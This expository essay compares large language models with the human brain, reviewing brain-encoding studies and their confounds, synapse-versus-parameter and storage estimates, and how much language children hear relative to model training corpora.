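One widely used set of recordings comes from volunteers who read short passages in a scanner, on subjects such as accordions and clarinets. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue containing a few hundred thousand neurons. Everyone read the passages three times, and the researchers averaged the readings to reduce noise. Studies of this kind usually keep only the voxels in each volunteer's language areas, called the language network.

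The same sentences then go through a language model, and the researchers record its activations, for example at the last word of each sentence. A small version of GPT-2 has 768 activations in each layer, so each sentence becomes a list of 768 numbers, h₁ to h₇₆₈. A linear regression finds the weights that best turn this list into the activity of one voxel:

predicted activity = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈

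The researchers fit the weights on about 80 per cent of the sentences and use them to predict activity for the rest. Testing on unseen sentences is essential because the larger part of the experiment has only 384 sentences, and a regression with more weights than sentences can fit its own data perfectly even if the numbers are random. Many studies also use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on the unseen sentences, averaged over several rounds with different sentences held back.

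No model could reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings contain noise from the scanner and from the volunteers' wandering thoughts. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation they would expect from the best possible model. They often do this by predicting one volunteer's brain activity from the other volunteers' activity. They then divide the model's score by the ceiling.

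Suppose a model's predictions correlate with a voxel's activity at 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.30. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.80, so a paper could report that the model reached 80 per cent of the ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.20, the same model would score 120 per cent. But in either case the predictions explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in the voxel's activity, because the share explained is the square of the correlation. The 80 per cent figure compares the model with what is predictable, while the 6 per cent figure compares it with everything the scanner measured.

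Real ceilings vary by more than this. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) used a ceiling of 0.32 for the passages about accordions and other subjects. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) estimated the ceiling differently and got 0.09 and 0.14 for the two parts of the experiment. At the end of training, SmolLM2-360M, one of the models in the second paper, scored 105 per cent of the ceiling on these passages but only 5 per cent on a set of spoken stories. Its average over five datasets was 54 per cent, which is far from both results.

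### Prediction before the word arrives

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters, did best overall. On the recordings of people reading passages, it reached the noise ceiling, the highest score that noise in the data allows. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. Even networks with random parameters scored well above chance, which suggested that their design was partly brain-like before any training.

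An fMRI reading averages activity over several seconds, so it can't show whether the brain anticipates a word or only reacts to it. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine people with epilepsy while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers represented each word by numbers that reflect which other words it tends to occur with, and used those numbers to try to predict the signal at each electrode at different times before and after the word began.

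The predictions of brain activity were best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the start of a word, but they beat chance up to 800 milliseconds before it. GPT-2 sometimes predicted the wrong word. After "our story begins deep in the", for example, it predicted "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". In such cases, brain activity before the word corresponded to the word GPT-2 had predicted, and activity afterwards corresponded to the word people heard. This suggests that listeners had often made the same wrong guess.

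Neighbouring words are related, so activity before "rainforest" might also reflect the words that led up to it. Goldstein and colleagues removed the information carried by the immediately preceding word and still found the effect, although earlier words could have contributed. They concluded that brains and models both predict upcoming words, respond to surprise, and represent a word according to its context, but they did not claim that the two use the same internal mechanisms.

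In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) reached a similar conclusion about prediction from recordings of 102 people reading 400 separate sentences. A model's similarity to the brain depended mainly on how well it could predict words from their context. But *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes that good predictors may match the brain because predicting words leads a model to discover generally useful features of language. A brain could have the same features without having learned them by prediction.

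### How much training the match needs

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether language models keep matching the brain more closely as their predictions improve during training. They used eight models from Pythia, a family of text-only models whose developers saved copies during training. The models have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers compared 34 copies of each, from before training to about 300 billion tokens, with five sets of brain recordings.

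Larger models have more activations, which gives the regression more predictors. To make the comparison fair, the researchers selected 128 units from each model that responded more to sentences than to made-up words, using the same kind of test that locates the language network in people. They also held back whole topics or story segments for testing, so that the regression could not benefit from training on other sentences from the same passage.

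For the first 128 million tokens of training, the models matched brain recordings about as well as an untrained model did. The match then rose sharply and peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens. For the rest of training it stayed level or fell, and the largest model finished with a lower average score than the one-billion-parameter model. The relation between better prediction and a better brain match also faded after about 2 billion tokens. From around then, the larger models' surprisal predicted how long people spend reading each word less accurately, as the models became better than people at predicting the next word.

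The match between models and brain recordings rose and levelled off at about the same time as formal competence, measured with tests of grammar. It was less closely related to functional competence, measured with six tests of world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving after the match had levelled off. This fits the evidence from brain scans and aphasia that the language network does little reasoning. Learning to solve a physics problem may therefore not improve a model's match to that network.

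*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that as training goes on, models come to predict activity in the left hemisphere better than in the right. This difference also emerges alongside formal rather than functional competence. The language network lies mainly in the left hemisphere, so we would expect this pattern if the models were learning something specific to language.

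Timing alone can't show that grammar causes the match, because a model also learns many other things in its first few billion tokens, including what words mean. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reports that word meanings contribute more to the match than sentence structure does. Both findings could be true if models learn grammar and word meanings at about the same stage.

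Hosseini and colleagues asked whether a model needs more words than a child hears to match brain recordings. They trained GPT-2 models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. On the passages, the model trained on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears by age ten, scored about as well as the fully trained GPT-2. The models trained on 1 million and 10 million words did significantly worse. In a second experiment, the score of a GPT-2 model trained on a larger corpus levelled off after about a billion tokens.

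The comparison with a child is imperfect because the training procedure went through the 100 million words more than a dozen times, for a total of about 1.9 billion tokens, while a child doesn't hear every conversation a dozen times. A different kind of model, which learns by filling in missing words, still matched the brain less closely after training on 100 million words than its fully trained version did. But both this study and the one by AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the match levels off long before a model has read trillions of words. The rest of the text that current models read must therefore mainly teach them things that don't improve their match with the language network.

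This makes the match a poor basis for broad claims about today's systems. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* quotes a journalist who presents the Pythia study's results as support for seeing commercial AI as "profoundly brain-like". Commercial models receive far more training than the Pythia models needed to reach their peak match with the brain, and the study gives no reason to expect that the extra training brings them closer to it.

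### What simple features can explain

A high score can also come from features that have little to do with understanding language. Blood oxygen changes slowly, so the brain activity recorded for one sentence resembles that for the next, whatever the sentences mean. If researchers choose their test sentences at random, most will come from the same passages as the sentences used to fit the regression. Schrimpf and colleagues divided their sentences at random, as did Hosseini and colleagues.

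In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built features that recorded only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were near it, with no information about its words. When the test sentences were chosen at random, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 82 per cent of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in one part of the experiment, and 63 per cent in the other.

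When the researchers then held back whole passages, as AlKhamissi and colleagues later did, GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in measured activity, before any adjustment for noise. They added simple features one group at a time to find out what accounted for this. The table shows what percentage of GPT2-XL's explained variation each combination accounted for in the two parts of the experiment.

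| Features in the regression | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| The above, plus word meanings that ignore context | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| The above, plus the sense of each word in context | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| The above, plus sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

Word representations that ignore context use the same numbers for "mouse" whether it refers to an animal or a computer device. Once the regression included these representations and the sentence's length and position, the more sophisticated features added fairly little to its predictions.

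Sentence length and position also accounted for almost everything that an untrained GPT2-XL could predict about the brain recordings. Feghhi and colleagues added up the network's activations over all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences tended to produce larger totals even though the parameters were random. The predictions can therefore be explained without assuming that the network's design made it process language like a brain.

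GPT2-XL did no better on the other two datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used. For the electrode recordings of people reading single sentences, word position accounted for 82 per cent of what the trained model explained. For the recordings of people listening to stories, the model's predictions were no more accurate than a constant guess.

These results seriously weaken the claim that the brain and GPT2-XL process sentences in the same way. They do less damage to the idea that models learn something about human thought from text, because the word meanings in the table came from text too. Feghhi and colleagues got similar results with GloVe, an older method that represents each word based on the words that tend to appear near it, and represents it the same way in every sentence. Patterns of word use therefore contain information about how the brain responds to meaning, even if most of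 what these recordings can detect doesn't require a large language model.

The studies also had limited data from each person, and Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that larger recordings might show that context matters more. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that holding back whole topics halved their trained models' raw score, but these models still scored about twice as high as untrained ones. Training therefore improves the match, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from anything more than the meanings of individual words.

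### Similar states, different computations

Even a match that depended on whole sentences would not show how the brain forms its representations. Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lost in Translation* that quite different networks all produce internal states that correlate with brain activity. GPT models use only the preceding words, BERT uses the words on both sides, and an older type of network called an LSTM carries a running summary from one word to the next. Researchers disagree about which matches the brain best. If these methods match brain activity about equally well, a close match for one of them is weak evidence that the brain uses it.

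Tosato and colleagues recommend comparing the effects of interfering with brains and with language models. Brain injuries and electrical stimulation show which parts of the brain people need for particular language tasks, and researchers can similarly disable or stimulate parts of a model. If comparable changes caused comparable errors, this would be much better evidence that brains and models share a method than a correlation between their undisturbed states.

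*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* compares the layers of GPT2-XL and Llama 2 with electrical recordings from Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe. Deeper layers correspond to later activity there, which the paper takes as evidence of shared computational principles. A shared order is more informative than a single overall score, but different procedures can go through similar stages in the same order. A model and a brain might both process words before phrases, for instance, because phrases are made of words.

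Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained models to predict brain activity poorly while keeping them good at predicting text, and compared them with similar models that matched the brain well. The mismatched models did substantially worse on a set of more than 200 language tasks, including tests of meaning, grammar and reasoning. This is good evidence that the match reflects more than sentence length and scanner noise, but it doesn't show that models and brains process language in the same way. If word meanings account for much of the match, training a model to lose the match may damage its knowledge of word meanings, which would make almost any language task harder.

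*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a study of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Models predicted brain activity in all three languages, so the match isn't limited to English. The researchers also compared how well each layer matched the brain with measures of the models' surprisal and of how many dimensions each layer's representations use. Surprisal should follow the same pattern across layers as the brain match if the match comes from prediction, and the number of dimensions should if it comes from compressing information. Neither followed that pattern. The researchers suggest that the match instead reflects relationships between word meanings that models and brains share.

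### Outside the language network

The study of three languages found that models also predicted activity in areas that combine information from several senses, and in structures beneath the cortex. The models could have predicted this activity without learning to do what those areas do. A story about a storm may affect a listener's attention, memory and emotion, and a model that represents the word "storm" could help predict all of these responses even if it had none of them itself.

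AlKhamissi and colleagues checked the part of the visual cortex that first processes what the eyes see, where they expected training to make no difference. The Pythia models' match with this area barely changed during training, while their match with the language network rose. The models apparently learned little from text about early visual processing that would help predict activity there.

For human thought, the more interesting brain areas are those that respond when people solve problems or consider what someone else believes. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test these areas, because the sentences in public datasets don't engage them reliably and responses vary too much from person to person. Experiments that engage them often compare a block of hard arithmetic problems with a block of easy ones. This gives one reading per block, but the regression needs one per problem. With suitable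 recordings, they expect the match in problem-solving areas to follow functional competence as models get better at reasoning. Those trained to reason step by step would be natural models to test.

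## Comparing a model's parameters with the brain's synapses

Even a model that processed language exactly as a brain does might be too small to hold what a person knows. The usual way to judge its size is to compare its parameters with the brain's synapses, because parameters and synapses are where the two systems store most of what they have learned.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods that train today's neural networks, said in a television interview that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, while the human brain has about 100 trillion (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise*, 2023). He added that a chatbot still knows far more than a person does, which suggested to him that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

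In effect, Hinton divides the amount of knowledge by the number of connections. If a chatbot knew only as much as a person, each of its connections would still hold 100 times as much knowledge as one of the person's. This ratio is evidence of how well the two learn only if the counts are roughly right, a parameter is comparable to a synapse, and most of the brain's synapses are available for the sort of knowledge that chatbots have.

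### How many synapses a brain has

Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain, so researchers estimate the number. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts with the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which has about 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion synapses in total. The neocortex takes up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume and uses about 44 per cent of its energy. Dividing 140 trillion by each of these shares gives a range of roughly 180 to 320 trillion synapses for the whole brain.

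The number of neurons is less certain than most textbooks suggest. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the standard figure of 86 billion to a study of four men's brains. A later study used the same method on five women's brains and found an average of 67 billion. Goriely calculates that the data are consistent with averages from 61 to 99 billion, and finds no clear explanation for the difference between the studies. Most of these neurons are in the cerebellum, where most neurons have only a few synapses, so the cortex matters more for the total number of synapses. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies of the cortex, which found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons.

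Estimates of the number of synapses per neuron vary much more. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) considers 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 synapses per neuron to cover the range in the literature. He also halves the total, because adding up every neuron's connections counts each synapse twice, once for each neuron it connects.

Another method multiplies synapse density by tissue volume. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre. If the cortex contains about half a litre of grey matter, it has about 330 trillion synapses, more than twice the figure that AI Impacts uses. Hinton's 100 trillion is a reasonable round number, but the true number could be several times larger.

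### How many parameters a model has

Developers know exactly how many parameters their models have, but many no longer publish the number. The table therefore mixes published counts with estimates.

| Model | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Published |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 1.8 trillion | Unofficial estimate |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1 trillion | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | Published |
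| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | About 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2 trillion) | Estimated from factual knowledge |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | About 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1 trillion) | Estimated from factual knowledge |

The last two estimates come from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which infers a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. Li wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research topics of little-cited computer scientists, and tested 93 models of known size on them. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li used this relationship to estimate the sizes of models with unpublished parameter counts from their scores.

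Small differences in score therefore lead to large differences in estimated size. GPT-5.5 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5, but its estimated size is about a third larger. Refusals also distort the results. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 236 billion parameters and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, more than a trillion, and he attributes the gap to the newer model declining to answer more often. He could check his estimates against only two models known to have more than a trillion parameters.

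These estimates can't be used to test Hinton's claim about knowledge per connection. Li assumes that closed models store about as many facts per parameter as open ones, so if a company found a way to store more facts per parameter, Li's method would overestimate the size of its model.

### The whole brain or only the language areas

Much of the brain handles vision, movement and the regulation of the body, so it may be fairer to compare a text-only model with only the areas that deal with language. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, a deliberately low figure, it would have 16 trillion synapses. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which neurologists traditionally associate with language, cover about three of the roughly 50 regions on a standard map of the cortex, or 6 per cent. If synapses are evenly distributed, these two areas would have about a trillion. A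 more cautious share of 2.5 to 4.4 per cent gives 400 to 700 billion.

The table shows how much the comparison depends on these choices. The rows with 7,000 synapses per neuron use AI Impacts' figure of 20 billion neurons. The last column uses Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5, which could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

| What is counted | Synapses | Multiple of GPT-3 | Multiple of GPT-5.5 |
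|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 180–320 trillion | 1,000–1,800 | 38–68 |
| Cortex, 7,000 per neuron | 140 trillion | 800 | 30 |
| Cortex, 1,000 per neuron | 16 trillion | 91 | 3.4 |
| Language areas, 7,000 per neuron | 8.4 trillion | 48 | 1.8 |
| Language areas, 1,000 per neuron | 1 trillion | 5.5 | 0.2 |

So the brain could be more than a thousand times the size of GPT-3 or only about five times, and GPT-5.5 might already have more parameters than the language areas have synapses. A fair comparison would include more than the language areas, because language models also solve equations and work out what other people believe, and people seem to do these things mainly with other parts of the brain. It would include less than the whole brain, because a text-only model has no body to control. Nobody knows how many synapses people use for the abilities that language models have.

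### Why the exchange rate keeps changing

In 2022, the low count of synapses in the language areas seemed to fit the parameter counts of large language models rather well. Google's PaLM, one of the largest at the time, had 540 billion parameters, and its command of language was in some ways close to a person's. One might have concluded that a parameter and a synapse contribute about equally to language ability.

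Hearing doesn't fit this pattern. The auditory cortex makes up about 7 per cent of the cortex, so it has about a trillion synapses even at 1,000 per neuron. OpenAI's Whisper has fewer than two billion parameters and transcribes speech nearly as accurately as people do. The auditory cortex also locates sounds, recognises voices and follows music, but these abilities seem unlikely to explain a more than 500-fold difference. Models that recognise or generate images are also far smaller than the visual cortex.

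The match in size between language models and the brain's language areas didn't last either. By early 2024, models with seven billion parameters were outperforming GPT-3, which has 25 times as many. The large models of 2022 had evidently been using their parameters inefficiently, and the match was probably a coincidence. If a much smaller network can do the same work, either the brain also uses its synapses inefficiently or it uses them for something else.

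Li's results help separate skills from facts. He cites the Densing Law, a finding that the capability developers can get from a given number of parameters doubles about every three and a half months. A model with seven billion parameters from 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on some widely used tests. If the same were true of obscure facts, scores on his questions should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by only about 0.1 points a month, too little to distinguish from no change.

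Li's explanation is that a reasoning method can be stored more compactly once someone finds a better way to express it, while a fact such as the year a club was founded has to be stored outright. A model's parameter count is therefore a fairly stable guide to how many facts it can hold, but a poor guide to how well it can reason. So Hinton's comparison is more useful for factual knowledge than for intelligence in general.

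### Bits in a synapse and bits in a parameter

Another way to compare the two is by how much information each can store. Li gives the example of a founding year known to lie between 1500 and 2025. There are about 500 possibilities, so storing the right one takes about nine bits. At two bits per parameter, that would take four or five parameters.

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues measured how much information a synapse can store by comparing pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus, a region important for forming memories. In each pair, the same incoming fibre makes both synapses on the same branch of a neuron. Both have received the same signals, so learning should have made them equally strong, and any difference shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The researchers measured the size of the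 spines, the tiny bulges on which these synapses sit, because larger spines have stronger synapses.

The paired spines were nearly identical. Their volumes typically varied by about 8 per cent around their average, whereas the largest spines in the sample were 60 times the size of the smallest. The number of sizes that one could tell apart over that range is

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

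where 0.083 is the typical variation and 1.015 sets how reliably one must be able to distinguish neighbouring sizes. Each distinguishable size is about 17 per cent larger than the one below it. Choosing among 26 options takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

This figure comes from only 17 pairs of spines from three rats. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* used a different method and found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine in mammals, which corresponds to 4 to 10 distinguishable states.

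Researchers can estimate how much information a parameter stores by training a model on material that can only be memorised and measuring how much it retains. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented facts and found a capacity of about two bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. As they added data, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the task, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for small models that had to memorise random labels.

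Estimates of how much a synapse and a parameter store are about the same, but they measure different things. Bartol and colleagues counted the synaptic states that an observer with a microscope could tell apart, while Morris and colleagues measured how much a whole network could reproduce. A computer typically stores a parameter in 16 bits, enough for 65,536 values, but only a fraction of this capacity becomes retrievable knowledge. Much of a synapse's capacity may be lost in the same way. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach such limits on capacity, whereas a brain must retrieve memories through the activity of neurons.

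The same paper describes a kind of storage that would raise the brain's total. A neuron can grow a synapse in a new place, and if there are 1,000 possible places, the synapse's location can store up to ten bits. A language model's design fixes its connections, and training changes only their strengths. According to Nowinski, a computer would need about 7 petabytes to list which neurons connect to which in a brain with 100 billion neurons and 10,000 connections each. Adding that figure to the brain's memory would greatly overstate what a person has learned, because genes and chance also shape the wiring.

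The next table leaves out wiring and multiplies the number of connections by the bits in each. For the models, it uses 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

| System | Connections | Bits per connection | Total storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 180–320 trillion | 1.9–4.7 | 43–188 terabytes |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 2–3.6 | 44–79 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 2–3.6 | 400–720 gigabytes |
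| GPT-5.5 (estimated size) | 1.5–15.1 trillion | 2–3.6 | 0.4–6.8 terabytes |

On these figures, the brain has at least 500 times as much storage as GPT-3, and could have anywhere from about 6 to 500 times as much as GPT-5.5. The brain's totals are also generous, because they include everything its synapses could hold, even though the brain may not be able to retrieve all of it.

### Complicated neurons and reused parameters

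Some researchers think that even one parameter per synapse undercounts the brain's effective parameters, because a neuron does more than add up its inputs. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that they needed artificial neural networks with five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed computer simulation of a single neuron from a rat's cortex. If every neuron is equivalent to a deep network, the brain might have many more effective parameters than synapses.

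But a complicated neuron does not necessarily store much learned information. Neurons of the same type could share nearly all of this machinery, which genes would build and experience would only partly adjust. Similarly, a computer chip is complicated, but its transistors are not part of what a language model has learned. The result suggests that the brain may do far more computation per synapse than a model does per parameter. This difference matters for speed and skill, but much less for how many facts each can hold.

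Models also reuse their parameters in ways that a brain can't. A network that recognises images can apply the same small set of parameters to every part of a picture, but the brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field, even if they all detect the same kinds of edge. This could largely explain why vision models are so much smaller than the visual cortex. It explains less about language, because people hear words one after another and can use the same synapses for each.

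A language model applies the same parameters to every word of a prompt, and can process all the words at the same time. A longer prompt therefore takes more computation but no more parameters, so counting parameters understates how much work the model does.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which part of the network is divided into separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters may use only a small fraction of them for any one token. Li found that the total number of parameters accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in such models' scores on factual knowledge, compared with 41 per cent for the number in use at one time. The total is therefore the better number to compare with synapses when the question is about knowledge. The brain doesn't use all its neurons at once either, so comparing only a model's active parameters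 with all the brain's synapses would be lopsided.

### How much people remember

Storage capacity is only an upper limit on what someone knows. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate how quickly people take in information they can later recognise or recall, and how quickly they forget it. He concluded that an adult accumulates about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime. In 2019, Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that knowing English takes about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. Most of their estimate was for word meanings, and very little for grammar.

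If Landauer was right, the brain has at least 180,000 synapses for every bit that people can show they remember. A model storing two bits per parameter would need 500 million parameters to store that much, and at the same rate GPT-3 could store about 350 times as much. This supports Hinton's premise that chatbots know more than people, at least for knowledge that can be written down.

It also casts doubt on his comparison, because most of the brain's synapses can't be holding knowledge of this kind. Landauer's estimate covers what people can report or recognise in a memory test, which leaves out what the brain has learned about balancing on ice or turning light on the retina into a view of a room. Dividing a person's factual knowledge by all of their synapses makes the brain look like a poor learner partly because it omits most of what the brain has learned.

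A model has also been trained on far more text than anyone could read, so a person may know fewer facts because they came across fewer, however well they learned from them. Testing whether a model's learning method is better than the brain's would require giving both the same material and measuring what they retained. Hinton's comparison does not do this, but it does show that a trillion connections can hold more facts than a person knows.

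The 12.5 million bits estimated for English would fit into about six million parameters at two bits per parameter. The smallest GPT-2 has nearly 20 times as many, and its text still often becomes incoherent. Storing the facts of a language is evidently a small part of using it, since the same parameters are also used to determine which facts matter in a sentence and what should follow from them.

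### What the other 999 parts do

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, compares GPT-3 with the brain in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). GPT-3 has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. If each synapse is worth many parameters, as some neuroscientists think, GPT-3 might be only a hundred-thousandth the size of a brain. Yet it can write essays, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. Branwen asks what other 99,999 things the brain does that each need an entire GPT-3, and even if a synapse is worth only one parameter, there are 999 to explain.

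Seeing, hearing, moving the body and forming new memories, none of which GPT-3 can do, probably don't account for most of the 999 parts. A mouse does all of these with a brain about a thousand times smaller than a human one, so by this measure a whole mouse would account for roughly one part. People see more detail than mice and have much more dexterous hands, but it would be surprising if these improvements accounted for most of the rest.

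Alternatively, much of the brain may be redundant. Branwen points out that children can lose a hemisphere and still develop well, and that differences in brain size between people have a surprisingly small effect on intelligence. But brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have favoured smaller ones if the extra synapses did nothing useful. The ability to recover from a childhood injury might justify some spare capacity, but probably not a thousandfold surplus.

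Branwen proposes that the extra synapses help people learn from little experience. Adding parameters to a network can make it generalise better even when it already has more than enough to memorise its training data. He suggests that the brain is an enormous network that changes quickly in response to a small amount of varied experience. Such a network might remember few details but be unusually good at finding general rules. He calls the idea speculative and unlikely to be true. Researchers could test it by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, with large changes at each step, and seeing whether they handled unfamiliar problems better than ordinary models.

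If he is right, the advantage Hinton gives to language models belongs to the brain. The brain would hold little knowledge per synapse because it uses its synapses to learn more from each experience, while a language model can be small because it has so much to read. We can't tell from the counts alone whether this or Hinton's explanation is correct, since both predict a large brain that knows fewer facts than a small model. But the counts make it unlikely that current models lack room for what people know and can put into words. A model could have room for a fact and still need to read it many more times than a person would before it could use it.

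## What is learned from a child's amount of language and from trillions of words

A child can hold a conversation, follow a story and argue after hearing far fewer words than a large language model is trained on. If a model could learn the same things from as few words as a child, it would mostly be learning other things from the rest of its training text. Researchers have tested whether models can do this by training them on about as much language as a child hears, and sometimes on recordings of what particular children heard.

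### Counting the words

A common estimate is that a 13-year-old has encountered about 100 million words. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, take it from a 2017 study by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues, which used all-day recordings of young children. In such studies, the child wears a small recorder, and a program called LENA counts the adult words spoken nearby, leaving out words from televisions and other devices (*The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China*). Extending the daily count over the years and rounding it gives a total for childhood. A total of 100 million words over 13 years is about 21,000 words a day.

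The result is only a rough guide, because recordings of young children can't show how much a teenager reads or hears at school. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study for the claim that English speakers reach maturity after hearing fewer than 100 million words.

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear between about 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much talk surrounds them. By age 13, that comes to between 16 million and 156 million words. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, so a 20-year-old who reads that much may have heard and read 400 million words in total.

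Dwarkesh Patel, in his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, and arrives at about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years would give 210 million. Beren Millidge works out an upper limit in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) by imagining someone who reads 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years:

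250 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 80 ≈ 10.5 billion

The table compares these estimates with two training corpora. Meta's Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Patel estimates, without giving a source, that frontier models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions, so the last column uses 100 trillion as an example. The table counts each word as one token. If each word were two tokens, every multiple would be half as large.

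| Person | Words | Multiple for Llama 3 | Multiple for 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 2.5 million | 17 million |
| Thirteen-year-old | 100 million | 150,000 | 1 million |
| Adult, by Patel's estimate | 200 million | 75,000 | 500,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 37,500 | 250,000 |
| Someone who reads nonstop for 80 years | 10 billion | 1,500 | 10,000 |

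Trhlik and colleagues describe the gap between children and conventional models as three to four orders of magnitude, but the gap in their example of Llama 3 and a 13-year-old is more than five. Uncertainty about how much language children receive matters little when the gap is this large. Someone who did nothing but read would need about 1,500 lifetimes to get through Llama 3's corpus once.

The differences between children matter more for interpreting the gap between how much language children hear and how much models are trained on. Frank points out that a child who hears a tenth as much language as others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so that ability evidently doesn't depend on hearing 100 million words, or even 20 million.

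### Grammar from ten million words

In 2021, Yian Zhang and colleagues trained small models on 1 million, 10 million and 100 million words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They found that models need far less text to learn grammar than to learn commonsense knowledge. This fits the distinction that Mahowald and colleagues draw between formal and functional competence.

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, turned this kind of experiment into an annual competition. Teams train models on no more than 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The organisers provide a corpus that includes conversations with children, children's books, subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles, though teams may use their own text. The organisers hope to find cheaper ways to train models and to identify which features of a child's situation make language easier to learn.

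Most of the grammar tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. A typical pair from BLiMP, the best-known test, is:

- Mary likes her bike.
- Mary like her bike.

Researchers add up the surprisal of the tokens in each sentence, so they don't have to ask the model a question about the pair. The model gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence has the lower total. In this example, nearly all of the difference comes from how much more likely "likes" is than "like" after "Mary". BLiMP has 67,000 such pairs covering 12 areas of grammar, and guessing would get half of them right.

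*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, a review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (September 2026), reports best scores on the BLiMP grammar benchmark of 81 per cent for a model trained on 10 million words and 86 per cent for one trained on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and their pooled judgements reach 96. So ten times as much text added five percentage points, and most of what these models learned about grammar came from the first 10 million words.

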